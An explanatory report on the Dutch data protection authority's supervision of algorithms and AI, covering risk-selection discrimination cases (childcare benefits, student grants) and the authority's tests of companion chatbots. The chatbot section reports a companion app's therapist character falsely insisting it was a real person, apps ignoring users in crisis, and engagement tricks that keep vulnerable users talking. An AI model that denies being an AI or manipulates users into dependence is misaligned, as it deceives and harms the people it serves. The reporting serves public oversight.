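# Katja Mur and the Dutch data protection authority on algorithms and AI chatbots

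## Who is Katja Mur, and how does the Dutch privacy regulator track AI risk?

Katja Mur is a board member of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the independent Dutch data protection authority. The AP supervises every organisation in the Netherlands that handles personal data, from multinationals and the police to schools and sports clubs. It does so mainly under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Dutch call the AVG. Since January 2023 the AP has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) across Dutch regulators, and it publishes a periodic report on the risks it sees.

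The AP uses the word "algorithm" broadly. The first of those reports, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2023), covered systems that can affect individuals or groups by automating actions and decisions that people used to take themselves or that were not possible in that form before. A single scoring rule that flags benefit claims for a check fits this description, as does the language model behind a chatbot. A recurring subject is risk selection, the use of a score or rule to choose whom an organisation checks, refuses or pursues. Such a rule can discriminate by origin without mentioning it, because a seemingly neutral feature such as a postcode can act as a proxy.

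Mur appears in the AP's publications mostly alongside two colleagues. She signed the foreword to the annual report for 2022, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Jaarverslag 2022* (2023), with Aleid Wolfsen, then chair, and Monique Verdier, the vice-chair, so she had joined the board by the time it came out. In it, they announced that 2023 would be, among other things, the year of algorithm supervision. The three also signed the foreword to the report for 2024. Because they signed both forewords jointly, nobody can credit a sentence in them to Mur alone. She issued a statement under her own name about AI in debt collection on 29 October 2026.

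### The board and its new chair

Under the board regulations in Staatscourant (2025), the Dutch official gazette, the AP has a chair and two other members, one of whom the chair appoints as vice-chair. The three form a "collegial board", as it is called in Dutch administrative practice. They all take part in all of the AP's work, which covers supervision, enforcement, complaints, public information, advice on legislation and the running of the organisation. Under this arrangement, AI is not any one member's exclusive field. Verdier and Wolfsen made many of the AP's public statements on AI, and the AP issued others in its own name.

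Wolfsen chaired the AP for ten years. Geert Potjewijd succeeded him on 1 August 2026 for a five-year term, renewable once. The cabinet approved the appointment on the recommendation of Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice and security. DutchNews.nl's *Big tech lawyer to chair Dutch privacy watchdog AP* (2026) reports that Potjewijd had spent decades defending companies like Meta and TikTok against privacy claims. According to *Geert Potjewijd appointed chair of Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP)* (2026), published by his former law firm, De Brauw, he joined the firm in 1998, became a partner in 2007, led the Beijing office until 2014, was managing partner from 2016 to 2019 and co-headed the data protection practice for the last ten years. He has been in office for four months, which is too short a time to tell whether his background will make supervision lighter or better targeted.

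### What the AP can enforce and what it can only coordinate

The AP does two quite different jobs on AI, and press reports that call it "the AI regulator" tend to blur them.

Under the GDPR, the AP can investigate an organisation, reprimand it, order it to stop a practice on pain of a penalty payment, and fine it up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers apply to an algorithm whenever it processes personal data. In 2022 the AP fined the finance minister 3.7 million euros because the tax administration had unlawfully kept a blacklist of 270,000 people marked as fraudsters, often without good reason. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025) describes cases from 2024, including a fine of 290 million euros for Uber, which had sent European drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards, and a fine for Clearview,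 an American company that turned billions of photographs from the internet into a face-recognition database.

Fines are a visible but small part of this work. In 2024 the AP imposed six fines, four orders under penalty and seven reprimands. It also counted 2,213 mediation talks, compliance talks and letters explaining the rules, up from 677 in 2023. Courts review its sanctions. The AP had fined the police 50,000 euros for sending camera cars through Rotterdam during the pandemic without first assessing the privacy risks. In October 2024 the district court in The Hague lowered the fine to 30,000 euros, partly because the police had used the cars at the very start of the outbreak.

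The AP can also influence the use of algorithms before any violation occurs. An organisation that plans a risky use of personal data must consult the AP first if it cannot reduce the risk enough by itself. In 2022 the tax administration postponed a new process for handling fraud signals after the AP advised that it did not yet comply with the GDPR. In 2024 the AP gave a negative opinion on FaceF1nder, a police face-recognition system. The government must also submit draft laws that involve personal data to the AP for review. The AP completed 84 of these reviews in 2024 and objected in 12 cases to the draft proceeding as submitted.

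The AP's coordinating role originated separately, in a coalition agreement that promised a new algorithm supervisor within the AP to guard against discrimination, arbitrariness and a lack of transparency. The role that began in January 2023 was more limited than the word "supervisor" suggests. The AP would identify and analyse risks that cut across sectors and help other regulators work together, but those regulators would keep their existing powers and tasks. If the AP notices a problem with an algorithm in a medical device or a trading system, the regulator for that sector still has to act on it, unless personal data are involved and the GDPR gives the AP the power to act itself.

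The Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA) does this work. After a start-up phase in 2023, it became a separate directorate within the AP on 1 April 2024. It watches for risks, brings regulators together, and contributes to policy and guidance. Much of the cooperation takes place through a chamber for algorithms and AI in the platform of Dutch digital regulators, which met seven times in 2024. For its guidance work, the DCA has built up knowledge of transparency, auditing, governance and bias testing. The AP also joined the standards body NEN to help write the European technical standards that will accompany the EU's AI law.

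A separate programme at the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) strengthens GDPR supervision of algorithms that use personal data. The AP reported 2.61 million euros a year in structural funding for this supervision, and 0.35 million euros in 2022 to start its coordinating role.

### The AI Act and the missing Dutch law

The AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses, places detailed duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses and requires transparency about some others, including chatbots. The bans have applied since February 2025. To prepare for them, the AP published three calls for input in 2024, asking organisations which of the banned uses needed clarification. It also ran a pilot for a regulatory sandbox, in which start-ups and regulators work through the rules on a new AI product together, with a ministry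 and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate for digital infrastructure.

To enforce the AI Act, each member state must designate supervisors and set penalties, which can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice. On 7 November 2024, the AP and the RDI gave three ministries their joint final advice on dividing this supervision without leaving gaps between regulators. According to Legal 500's *The Netherlands Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government was still preparing an AI implementation act in August 2025, a year after the regulation had entered into force. Privacy-Web, in *Toezicht op discriminatie door algoritmes en AI-systemen moet beter*, has since listed a cabinet step on supervision of the EU rules. The national law determines what the AP may investigate and fine under the AI Act, but the AP can already use its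 GDPR powers over AI systems that process personal data.

An EU amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the heaviest duties, those for high-risk AI systems, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The first date applies to the uses that occupy the AP most, such as selecting people for jobs or benefits, and the second to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. Until the first date, the GDPR and equal-treatment law remain the main laws covering these selection uses.

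### The periodic risk report

The DCA's best-known product is the AI and Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands (RAN, from its Dutch title). According to the European University Institute's page on Gerald Hopster, one of the department's founders, the report appears twice a year in Dutch and English and is based on the department's own monitoring and analysis. Each edition combines an overview of general developments with chapters on particular uses of AI.

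The AP has admitted that the evidence behind the RAN is limited. In *Jaarverslag 2024*, it wrote that it still had only a limited view of which organisations use discriminating algorithms. That year it held introductory meetings with complaint desks and interest groups about how to recognise AI in the complaints they receive, which it called a first step towards sharing information on incidents. People turned down because of a hidden score will seldom know that the score exists, so they are unlikely to complain about it. The RAN is therefore better read as an informed judgement about where harm is likely than as a count of actual harm.

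The first edition, published in July 2023, covered the use of algorithms and named only algorithms in its title; AI was added later. The third edition, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024), published in summer 2024, had a tone of general warning. Its first key message was that the risks of AI called for undiminished vigilance from everyone, "from ministers to citizens and from CEOs to consumers". The chapters dealt with the pressure AI systems put on the supply of information in a democracy, democratic control over those systems, and profiling, where the AP recommended random samples as a check on discrimination. An appendix discussed why AI risks are so complex to manage.

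The chapter on democratic control led to a proposal that the AP put to the Dutch Senate in February 2025. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI* (2025) starts from the AP's coordinating role and its particular attention to discrimination, arbitrariness and transparency. The accompanying position paper from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) sets out a cycle in which elected representatives first set the limits within which government bodies may use algorithms. Those bodies then disclose, on their own initiative, which systems they use. Audit offices, ombudsmen and journalists investigate how responsibly the systems are used and report back to the representatives and the public, who can adjust the limits. The AP conceded that getting this cycle to work is difficult. Its weak point is disclosure, because when an agency does not disclose a system, the auditors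 have nothing to investigate and parliament never hears of it. The proposal also gives the AP no power to compel anyone beyond what it already has under the GDPR, which fits its role as a coordinator.

A later edition looked at companion apps, chatbots that companies offer as a virtual friend, partner or therapist. The sixth edition, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), is dated February 2026 and no longer has the word "risks" in its main title. Its subtitle refers to the "effects and risks" of developing and using AI, whereas the first edition put risks before effects and covered only use. The subtitle is weak evidence of a change of mind, but it fits the report's growth from a warning about government algorithms and the like into a broader survey of what AI does in Dutch society.

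### AI in recruitment

The sixth edition devotes one of its three chapters and its first key message to recruitment and selection. The AP found that the use of AI in hiring was rising sharply among both employers and applicants. Its examples span the hiring process, from software that drafts job advertisements to video interviews in which a virtual recruiter questions the candidate.

Any judgment of AI in hiring has to consider that both employers and applicants use it. An employer who receives many more applications because people can now write them with AI has a stronger reason to let software do the first sifting. Applicants who expect software to read their letters have a reason to write for the software. Neither side can easily stop alone, and employers learn less about applicants from their letters than they used to.

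The GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with a few exceptions. Its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer who wants to stay outside this rule needs meaningful human intervention, which means review by someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. A recruiter who sees only the twenty names a program ranked highest has not reviewed the rejection of the others. The AI Act also lists systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks, check the quality of the data and make human oversight possible, and since the Digital Omnibus those duties begin in December 2027. Applicants in the Netherlands therefore have to rely on older law for almost two years after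 the AP's chapter, while the AP reports that the use of these systems is spreading quickly.

### Money, and whether the AP enforces enough

The AP has said for years that it doesn't have enough money to do all its work. In the foreword for 2022, which Mur co-signed, it called for considerably more budget and staff. In its report for 2024, the AP said that complaints lay too long, companies waited for decisions, many requests for guidance went unanswered, and there was "as good as no room" for investigations on its own initiative. It considered the lack of such investigations especially serious for AI, because privacy violations through AI are often less visible and so do not reach it as complaints. A parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services had also judged the AP's budget inadequate.

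The justice ministry's contribution to the AP rose from 29.0 million euros in 2022 to about 36.3 million in 2023 and 45.5 million in 2024, and the AP's staff grew from 252 to 320 full-time positions during 2024. But for 2027 the AP has to manage with 56.8 million euros, 3.1 million less than in 2026, as Monterie (2026) reported from the national budget in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* ("Cut to AP weakens privacy supervision"). The cut of about 5 percent still leaves the AP with nearly twice what it received in 2022, but the AI Act is about to add to its work. In a short introduction to its tasks and its priorities for 2026 to 2028, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens lists the budget as an additional limiting factor.

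Demand has also gone up. The AP received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, 75 percent more than the year before, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year*. Most were about organisations that refused to say what data they held or to delete them. Part of the increase may be a return to the earlier level, because complaints had fallen unusually low in 2024, from 12,307 to 7,119. The AP attributed that drop to a new web form that sends people to the organisation itself first.

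Whether the AP uses its resources well is a separate dispute. *Evaluatie Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2024), by Zouridis, Leenes and colleagues from Tilburg University and the consultancy Berenschot, examined how the AP functions. The AP sent the evaluation to parliament in March 2025. It concluded that it had to communicate better and move closer to the organisations it supervises, and promised to report on its follow-up in the next annual report. The state secretary gave the government's response to the evaluation and to the advice of its supervisory committee in Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025), a letter to the House of Representatives dated 14 July 2025. The budget for 2027 came fourteen months after that letter.

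On 31 July 2026, the day before Potjewijd took office, the human rights organisation Amnesty International and the digital rights group Bits of Freedom wrote him an open letter of welcome, *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026). They hoped that the AP would put more into enforcement under his leadership, because compliance with privacy law was poor and European deregulation proposals were putting it under pressure. They pointed in particular to the government, which collects enormous amounts of data about citizens and regularly experiments with profiling.

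The two demands are compatible, but they draw on the same staff. Talking to a ministry takes less work than an investigation that has to hold up in court, and it can prevent harm, so the AP's turn towards talks and guidance is defensible. This approach works less well with an organisation that does not want help, or one whose algorithm nobody outside has noticed. To find such cases, the AP has to start investigations on its own initiative, and it said it had almost no capacity left for those.

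## When may an algorithm decide whom to check or pursue?

On 29 October 2026 the AP warned about debt collection agencies that use AI. Mur said that a collection claim can have serious consequences, since you may have to pay a lot of money, and that "AI can also make mistakes". Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026), a report from the news agency ANP, attributes to the AP, not Mur, the demand that an employee who can account for the outcome always take part in important decisions. Searches under Mur's name found no other statement by her on algorithms or discrimination. The more detailed positions on both come from the AP as an institution.

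The AP had examined a sample of agencies and found that they used AI to estimate the chance of collecting a debt and to search registers and the internet for information about the debtor, such as contact, bank and business details and social media activity. The AP acknowledged that this speeds up the work, but saw risks of wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment. Nieuws.nl mentions no violation and gives neither the number of agencies nor a count of errors, so its report does not show how often this use of AI harms anyone.

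Both uses can go wrong. A search can link a debt to the bank account or social media profile of someone who has the same name as the debtor. An estimate that draws on postcodes can lead an agency to put more pressure on people in one neighbourhood than on people in another who have the same debt. These concerns had reached parliament two years earlier in connection with the debt collector Intrum. According to papers of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch House of Representatives, the cabinet agreed in 2024 that AI in debt collection carries risks, and left it to Intrum's data protection officer and the AP to judge whether the company complied with the GDPR.

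### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch concern about such scores goes back to the childcare benefits scandal. For years the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The tax administration used a risk model to help choose whom to check. The model scored each application, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so a parent without it could score higher than a Dutch parent whose application was otherwise the same. The AP found three violations. The tax administration had unnecessarily kept data on Dutch citizens' second nationality, had used applicants' nationality to look for organised fraud, and had used it in the risk model. In December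 2021 the AP fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for these violations, separately from the 3.7 million euro fine for the blacklist of alleged fraudsters.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), the English version of the summer 2024 RAN, cites a parliamentary inquiry that also found a violation of the fundamental rights to privacy and equal treatment. It discusses the scandal alongside SyRI, a government system for detecting social security fraud. A court ruled that SyRI violated the right to privacy because outsiders could not sufficiently see or verify how it worked, and noted that it might discriminate unintentionally.

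### The checks on student grants

The tax administration's model used nationality openly. The student finance agency, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), discriminated without using it at all.

Dutch students who lived away from their parents could get a higher grant than those who lived at home, and DUO wanted to catch students who only pretended to have moved out. It gave students a risk score based on three criteria. According to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, students scored higher if they took a secondary vocational course rather than a higher vocational or university one, if they lived closer to their parents, and if they were younger. DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022.

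The AP published its findings on 11 November 2024. DUO had chosen the criteria based on "experience and common sense", and the AP found no objective justification for them. It concluded that DUO had breached Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR, which requires lawful, fair and transparent processing. Students with a non-European migration background scored higher on the criteria, so DUO checked them more often. The AP called this indirect discrimination, Computable reported. The education minister acknowledged the discrimination and apologised.

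DUO never tested the intuitions behind its criteria. The criteria seemed reasonable because someone who rents a room two streets from the parental home looks more suspicious than someone who rents one across the country. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) adds that the agency failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked. According to answers to questions in the Tweede Kamer, the consultancy PwC had already found that parts of the selection model lacked a substantive basis and that DUO had maintained the model badly.

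Checks on selected students could be intrusive. An outside firm visited the student's home or questioned the neighbours and reported to DUO, which could then reclaim the grant and add a fine, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer. The education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) told parliament in *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* about a ruling by the district court of Overijssel on 29 October 2024. The court found that the evidence in one student's case had been obtained unlawfully because the selection behind it was indirectly discriminatory, so DUO could not use it. On that reasoning, a discriminatory selection method is not justified by the fact that it finds a real offender.

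### How equal behaviour produces unequal records

DUO's criteria were proxies. The summer 2024 RAN uses the example of a fictitious travel insurer to show that a proxy can discriminate even if the data describe reality perfectly. If people with a migration background travel to certain countries more often, a fraud model that uses the destination can disadvantage them.

A fraud model learns from past cases, and an organisation only has past cases where it looked for them. In an invented example, an agency pays a benefit to 800 people in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, 5 percent of the claims contain an error, so there are 40 errors in A and 10 in B. The agency checks 40 people in each group and finds two errors in each.

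| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 |
| Actual errors | 40 (5%) | 10 (5%) |
| People checked | 40 | 40 |
| Errors found | 2 | 2 |
| Recorded errors per person in the group | 0.25% | 1% |

A model trained on these records, with unchecked people counted as error-free, will rate people in group B four times as risky as people in group A. The two groups behave identically, and the ratings differ only because the agency checked one in five people in B and one in twenty in A.

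The result depends on how the agency uses the score. If it makes each person's chance of a check proportional to the score, it will again check 40 people in each group, and the new records will show the same false ratio. If it checks the highest scores first, all 80 checks go to group B. Those checks find about four errors in B and none in A, so the next version of the model will give B even higher risk scores. The RAN calls this a negative feedback loop.

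Suppose the agency also checks 10 percent of everybody, chosen at random, which means 80 people from A and 20 from B. On average it will find four errors in A and one in B, or 5 percent of those checked in each group, so the claim that B is four times as risky has no support. In the RAN's own example, 95 percent of the claims the insurer's algorithm selects come from people of one nationality, but people of that nationality account for only 15 percent of the fraud in a random sample.

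The sample has to be big enough. With only 20 people from group B, the agency would find no errors in about one draw out of three, and might wrongly conclude that B is safer than A. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges that a sample needs enough cases to serve as a reference, and that the right percentage differs from one algorithm to another. It also warns that being drawn at random does not by itself justify a home visit. If an algorithm blocks people instead of selecting them for a check, as with a suspicious online order, the organisation can let a random share of the blocked cases through and see what happens.

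### Article 22 and the AP's five conditions

The GDPR does not forbid risk scores, but Article 22 bars solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including those in recruitment. Dutch law makes an exception for automated decisions that involve no profiling, but not for those based on profiling alone. A computer may therefore calculate a benefit from someone's income with no official involved, but it may not refuse the benefit on its own because the applicant resembles past fraudsters.

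That leaves the question of whether choosing someone for a check is already such a decision. In October 2024 the AP advised the state secretary for tax that it is not, provided that the score only determines which files staff will handle, and that any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. The organisation then needs no specific law for its risk selection, if it meets five conditions. Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a letter to parliament from the interior ministry, lists them:

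1. The organisation investigates possible discrimination in advance and deals with it.
2. It tests for discrimination periodically.
3. Any legal effects follow only after meaningful human intervention.
4. The selection has no other significant effects on the person.
5. The person can know about the selection if a decision follows.

A member of parliament, Ergin, asked whether European law was stricter than this. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa, that calculating a score can be an automated decision if another company relies strongly on it when deciding on a contract. The state secretary for justice addressed the question in a letter of 6 March 2025, Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025). The advice and the ruling are compatible only where the employee really decides. If staff follow a score almost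 every time, the score in effect determines the decision, even if an employee signs it.

The AP wrote its advice for the tax administration, but Article 22 also applies to companies, including debt collectors. Under that article, an agency that uses a score to sort its post is in a different position from one that uses the score alone to decide whom to take to court.

The requirement that selection have no other significant effects is hard to apply, and the interior ministry admits that public bodies are unsure which other effects count. A student visited by an inspector is affected whatever DUO decides afterwards. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report from Eindhoven University of Technology for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, points out that discrimination law counts a check prompted by risk profiling as a disadvantage even if no penalty follows. An organisation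 can therefore comply with Article 22 and still discriminate.

### Human review can be a formality

People tend to accept what a computer tells them, which is called automation bias. The summer 2024 RAN warned that human intervention can therefore look like a safeguard but do little. Weerts adds that a heavy workload makes the bias worse.

The government has weak evidence that employees meaningfully review the algorithm's selections. In 2025 the research firms Pro Facto and Hooghiemstra en Partners asked public bodies how their practice compared with the AP's conditions. The bodies answered that an employee always handles a selected file before anyone takes a decision, and the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties concluded that meaningful human intervention always takes place. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an employee can handle a file without the time or authority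 to depart from the score. The bodies were also describing their own work, and the ministry says the study was too limited to support general claims about public services. Better evidence would be how often staff clear the people the algorithm selects, and how long they spend on each file.

Employees can also introduce bias. Weerts cites an audit of DUO's process, which found that when staff selected students for home visits by hand, they chose those with a non-European migration background six times as often as those of Dutch or European origin. Removing the algorithm alone would therefore not have solved the problem.

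The AP suggests that organisations mix randomly chosen files with high-risk ones and not tell the inspector which is which, so that the inspector can't assume every file is suspicious. This makes the review more impartial, but it doesn't fix how files are selected. In the invented example, the four errors that the agency finds in group B are all real, and a careful reviewer would rightly confirm them. The 40 errors in group A would go unnoticed because nobody reviews those files.

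### What statistical tests miss

In its conditions on discrimination, the AP assumes that an organisation can measure it. Weerts reviewed the methods for doing so and interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector, and shows to what extent organisations can measure discrimination.

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of each group that the algorithm selects. A gap between groups does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in how often they break the rule. Analysts therefore also compare the false positive rate, the share of people who broke no rule but whom the algorithm selects anyway. In one of Weerts's examples, a tool selects 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women, but among those who broke no rule it selects 10 percent of each. To calculate the false positive rate, an organisation must know who broke no rule. It usually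 knows this only for people it has already checked, and the invented agency's records have the same flaw. Without further assumptions, it cannot estimate the rate reliably.

Random samples would supply the missing information, and Dutch organisations increasingly use them, but the interviewees named several obstacles. Inspectors dislike checks that seem pointless, and where violations are rare, a sample must be very large to contain any. Sometimes it would also be wrong to choose people at random. A bank, for example, should not lend to people who almost certainly can't repay just to improve its data. The AP's five conditions do not mention random samples, but without them, an organisation whose data all come from earlier checks will find it hard to test properly for discrimination.

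An organisation also can't detect some discrimination because it doesn't know who belongs to which group. The GDPR in principle forbids using special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, and the Netherlands has no general exception for bias tests. Researchers examined DUO using data on migration background from Statistics Netherlands, which holds no data on religion or sexual orientation. Very small groups are hard to compare because chance alone can produce large differences between them.

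Indirect discrimination is lawful only if the organisation pursues a legitimate aim by suitable, necessary and proportionate means, and even a perfect measurement can't settle whether it does. Weerts gives the example of treating the use of cash as an indicator of fraud. Some people find this fair, while others think the link is too weak given whom it affects, as there are many good reasons to pay in cash. What the model predicts matters as well. If an agency's records don't separate fraud from honest mistakes, a model trained on them may single out people who make more mistakes because Dutch is not their first language.

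There is also no simple technical fix. Leaving out the obvious proxies helps only a little, because a self-learning model will find the same pattern in combinations of other features. Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise the figures without addressing the cause. None of the 14 interviewees reported using such correction methods. Weerts recommends a slower approach: finding out where a difference comes from and dealing with that.

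The AP has since eased one of these obstacles for the tax administration. Monterie (2026) reported on 2 September, in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*, that the AP had told the finance ministry that the tax administration may use special categories of data to test its selection tools for bias. The tax administration must already hold the data lawfully, and the use must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The AP calls this a temporary solution while the tax administration looks for a permanent one, possibly through experimental legislation, and gives no general ruling for other bodies. It also forbids correcting bias by simply adding the protected characteristic to the tool and letting it count in the score.

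Letting the tax administration use sensitive data again is reasonable, though it may seem odd after the benefits scandal. An organisation that refuses to look at people's origin cannot find out whether it disadvantages them because of it, and the permission covers testing, not selection. The greater weakness is that the letter doesn't explain how to remove the bias a test reveals. It warns that correction can make a tool less accurate and must not lead to arbitrary results.

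### Whether to stop profiling

Some critics think better testing is not enough. After the DUO affair, Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) called for strict regulation of risk profiling. By July 2026 the demand went further. In their letter to the AP's new chair, Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom said they were among a growing number of organisations that want the government to stop using profiling algorithms. They argued that authorities keep using risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration despite its discriminatory effects, and that people with a low income, a disability or a migration background are among those it hits hardest. They also argued that public bodies don't need more explanation, because they know their obligations and refuse to change.

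The government wants to keep the tools and improve the safeguards. In January 2025 the state secretary for digitalisation, Szabó, answered the questions recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK)* (2025). He cited training in bias testing, the public algorithm register and a protocol for cases of discrimination. The protocol includes an emergency plan for stopping an algorithm and steps for informing and compensating the people affected. The bodies that use the systems remained responsible for preventing unlawful decisions.

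Eric van der Burg, Szabó's successor, sent the fuller reply on 12 June 2026. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties calls risk selection essential for bodies that handle very large numbers of files with limited staff, and concedes that it carries an inherent risk of discrimination. It also reports that public bodies have only begun testing for bias and have not made it routine. The bodies in the study do not mention in their decisions that risk selection played a role, although some are working on doing so. By the government's own account, practice falls short of the AP's conditions on testing and openness.

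The ministry promised a validated method for bias tests, a technical agreement on testing profiling algorithms, and research into whether risk selection should have its own basis in law after all. It also supports a tool from the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis that lets a third party test an algorithm without the agency seeing the sensitive data. Public bodies will get time to phase all this in, and any permanent funding depends on later budgets.

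A complete stop would have drawbacks that the critics' letter does not address. Agencies would still have to choose whom to check, either by lot, which finds fewer violations per check if the profile works, or by staff judgment, which went badly wrong at DUO. But the government's phased approach lets bodies keep using tools they have not properly tested, while the people selected rarely learn of it. A stricter middle course would be to suspend any tool whose owner cannot show a recent test, and to tell people immediately when a score led to the decision they received. Agencies could tell them by adding a sentence to the decision letter, without any new statistical method.

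## What did the regulator find when it tested AI chatbots?

The AP has tested nine companion apps and asked general chatbots such as ChatGPT which party a voter should choose. The AP and the consumer authority, the Autoriteit Consument & Markt (ACM), have also drafted guidelines for customer service chatbots. Wolfsen, then chair, spoke for the AP on companion apps and customer service, and Verdier spoke on voting advice. Searches for Mur's name found no statement by her on chatbots.

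### Nine virtual friends and therapists

The companion app test appeared in the fourth edition of the RAN, dated 12 February 2025. The test included apps that claim to improve the user's mental health. The technology news site IO+ reported that the AP picked nine of the most popular apps in the app stores and did not name them.

According to the AP's summary of the report, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *In het kort* (2025), the testers looked at whether a chatbot was open and consistent about being an AI, how it reacted to mental health problems, and what it did when a user was in crisis. In the crisis prompts, the user hinted at a crisis in words, hinted at it through an action, or stated it openly. Each time, the AP recorded whether the chatbot referred the user to an official source of help, and it concluded that the chatbots hardly ever did. They also gave "inappropriate and sometimes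 dangerous reactions" when users talked about their mental problems, according to DutchNews.nl's *Companion, therapy chatbots can be “addictive and damaging”* (2025).

Some of the apps hid that they were AI. On 21 October 2024 a tester asked the therapist character in a companion app, in English, whether it was a person. The chatbot answered "Yep 100% real live person", denied being a chatbot and asked why the tester would think otherwise. A user who believes this may also believe that the advice comes from a trained therapist.

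The chatbots gave worse answers in Dutch than in English. IO+ attributes their failure to recognise nuances partly to language models trained mainly on English texts. Nuance matters most when someone only hints at a crisis, so that may be when the app helps a Dutch user least.

The AP also warned that the apps can be addictive because they use techniques to keep people online. Privacy First, a Dutch campaign group, describes several of them. A chatbot ends its reply with a question so that the user writes back. The characters range from "dream partners" to psychologists. The voice option can open a screen that looks like an incoming or ongoing phone call. Some apps sell extras such as outfits for the character, and some therapy apps put up a paywall halfway through a conversation, when the user may already have confided something painful.

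Wolfsen said that the apps must make clear that users are not talking to a real person, and that privacy law requires the apps to be open about what happens to the sensitive information people share. The AI Act's duty to disclose a chatbot took effect only later, in August 2026, as NPO Radio 1's *AI-telefonist moet zich voortaan direct prijsgeven* reported. An app that answered like the "100% real" therapist would now very probably breach that duty.

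### How much the companion test proves

Testing nine apps with three crisis prompts produced 27 yes-or-no results. Chatbots can answer the same message differently each time, so these are too few to show how often an app fails. The scoring is also crude, because an app gets a yes for giving a helpline number even if bad advice follows, and a no for a calm, sensible reply without a referral. Even with so few tests, it is hard to excuse an app for giving no referral after a user openly states a crisis.

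The testers were also not patients. Someone who has talked to the same virtual friend every evening for months may react differently to its answers than a tester following a script. The test showed what the apps wrote, but not how their answers affected users.

The AP withheld the apps' names, so users could not avoid the worst ones, other researchers could not repeat the test on the same apps, and the companies had no public finding to answer. The cabinet responded at parliament's request in a letter of 21 August 2025, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025).

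The European consumer organisation BEUC, unlike the AP, named the apps in its later investigation. A law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris tested Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI for BEUC. According to BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), memory, emotional mirroring, human-like design and constant availability together create something like a lasting relationship, which risks harming users, especially minors and vulnerable people. This agrees with the AP's concern about dependence and makes it less likely that the AP had simply picked nine bad apps.

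Newer models do not necessarily behave better. Slides from a campaign group, which Better Internet for Kids (2026) published, compare OpenAI's GPT-5 with GPT-4 on prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. Researchers found harmful content in 53 percent of GPT-5's responses, against 43 percent for GPT-4. GPT-5 also ended with a follow-up prompt in 99 percent of cases, against 9 percent for GPT-4, so companion apps were no longer the only chatbots that prolonged conversations. The researchers were looking for harmful answers, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.

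### Which party should I vote for?

On 21 October 2025, eight days before the general election, the AP warned voters not to ask chatbots for voting advice. It had compared ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Grok from Elon Musk's xAI and Le Chat from the French company Mistral with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, the two best-known Dutch voting aids. Users of a voting aid respond to a list of political statements, and the tool uses a fixed rule to compare their responses with the parties' positions, so someone who gives exactly the same answers as the Christian democratic CDA will see the CDA ranked first.

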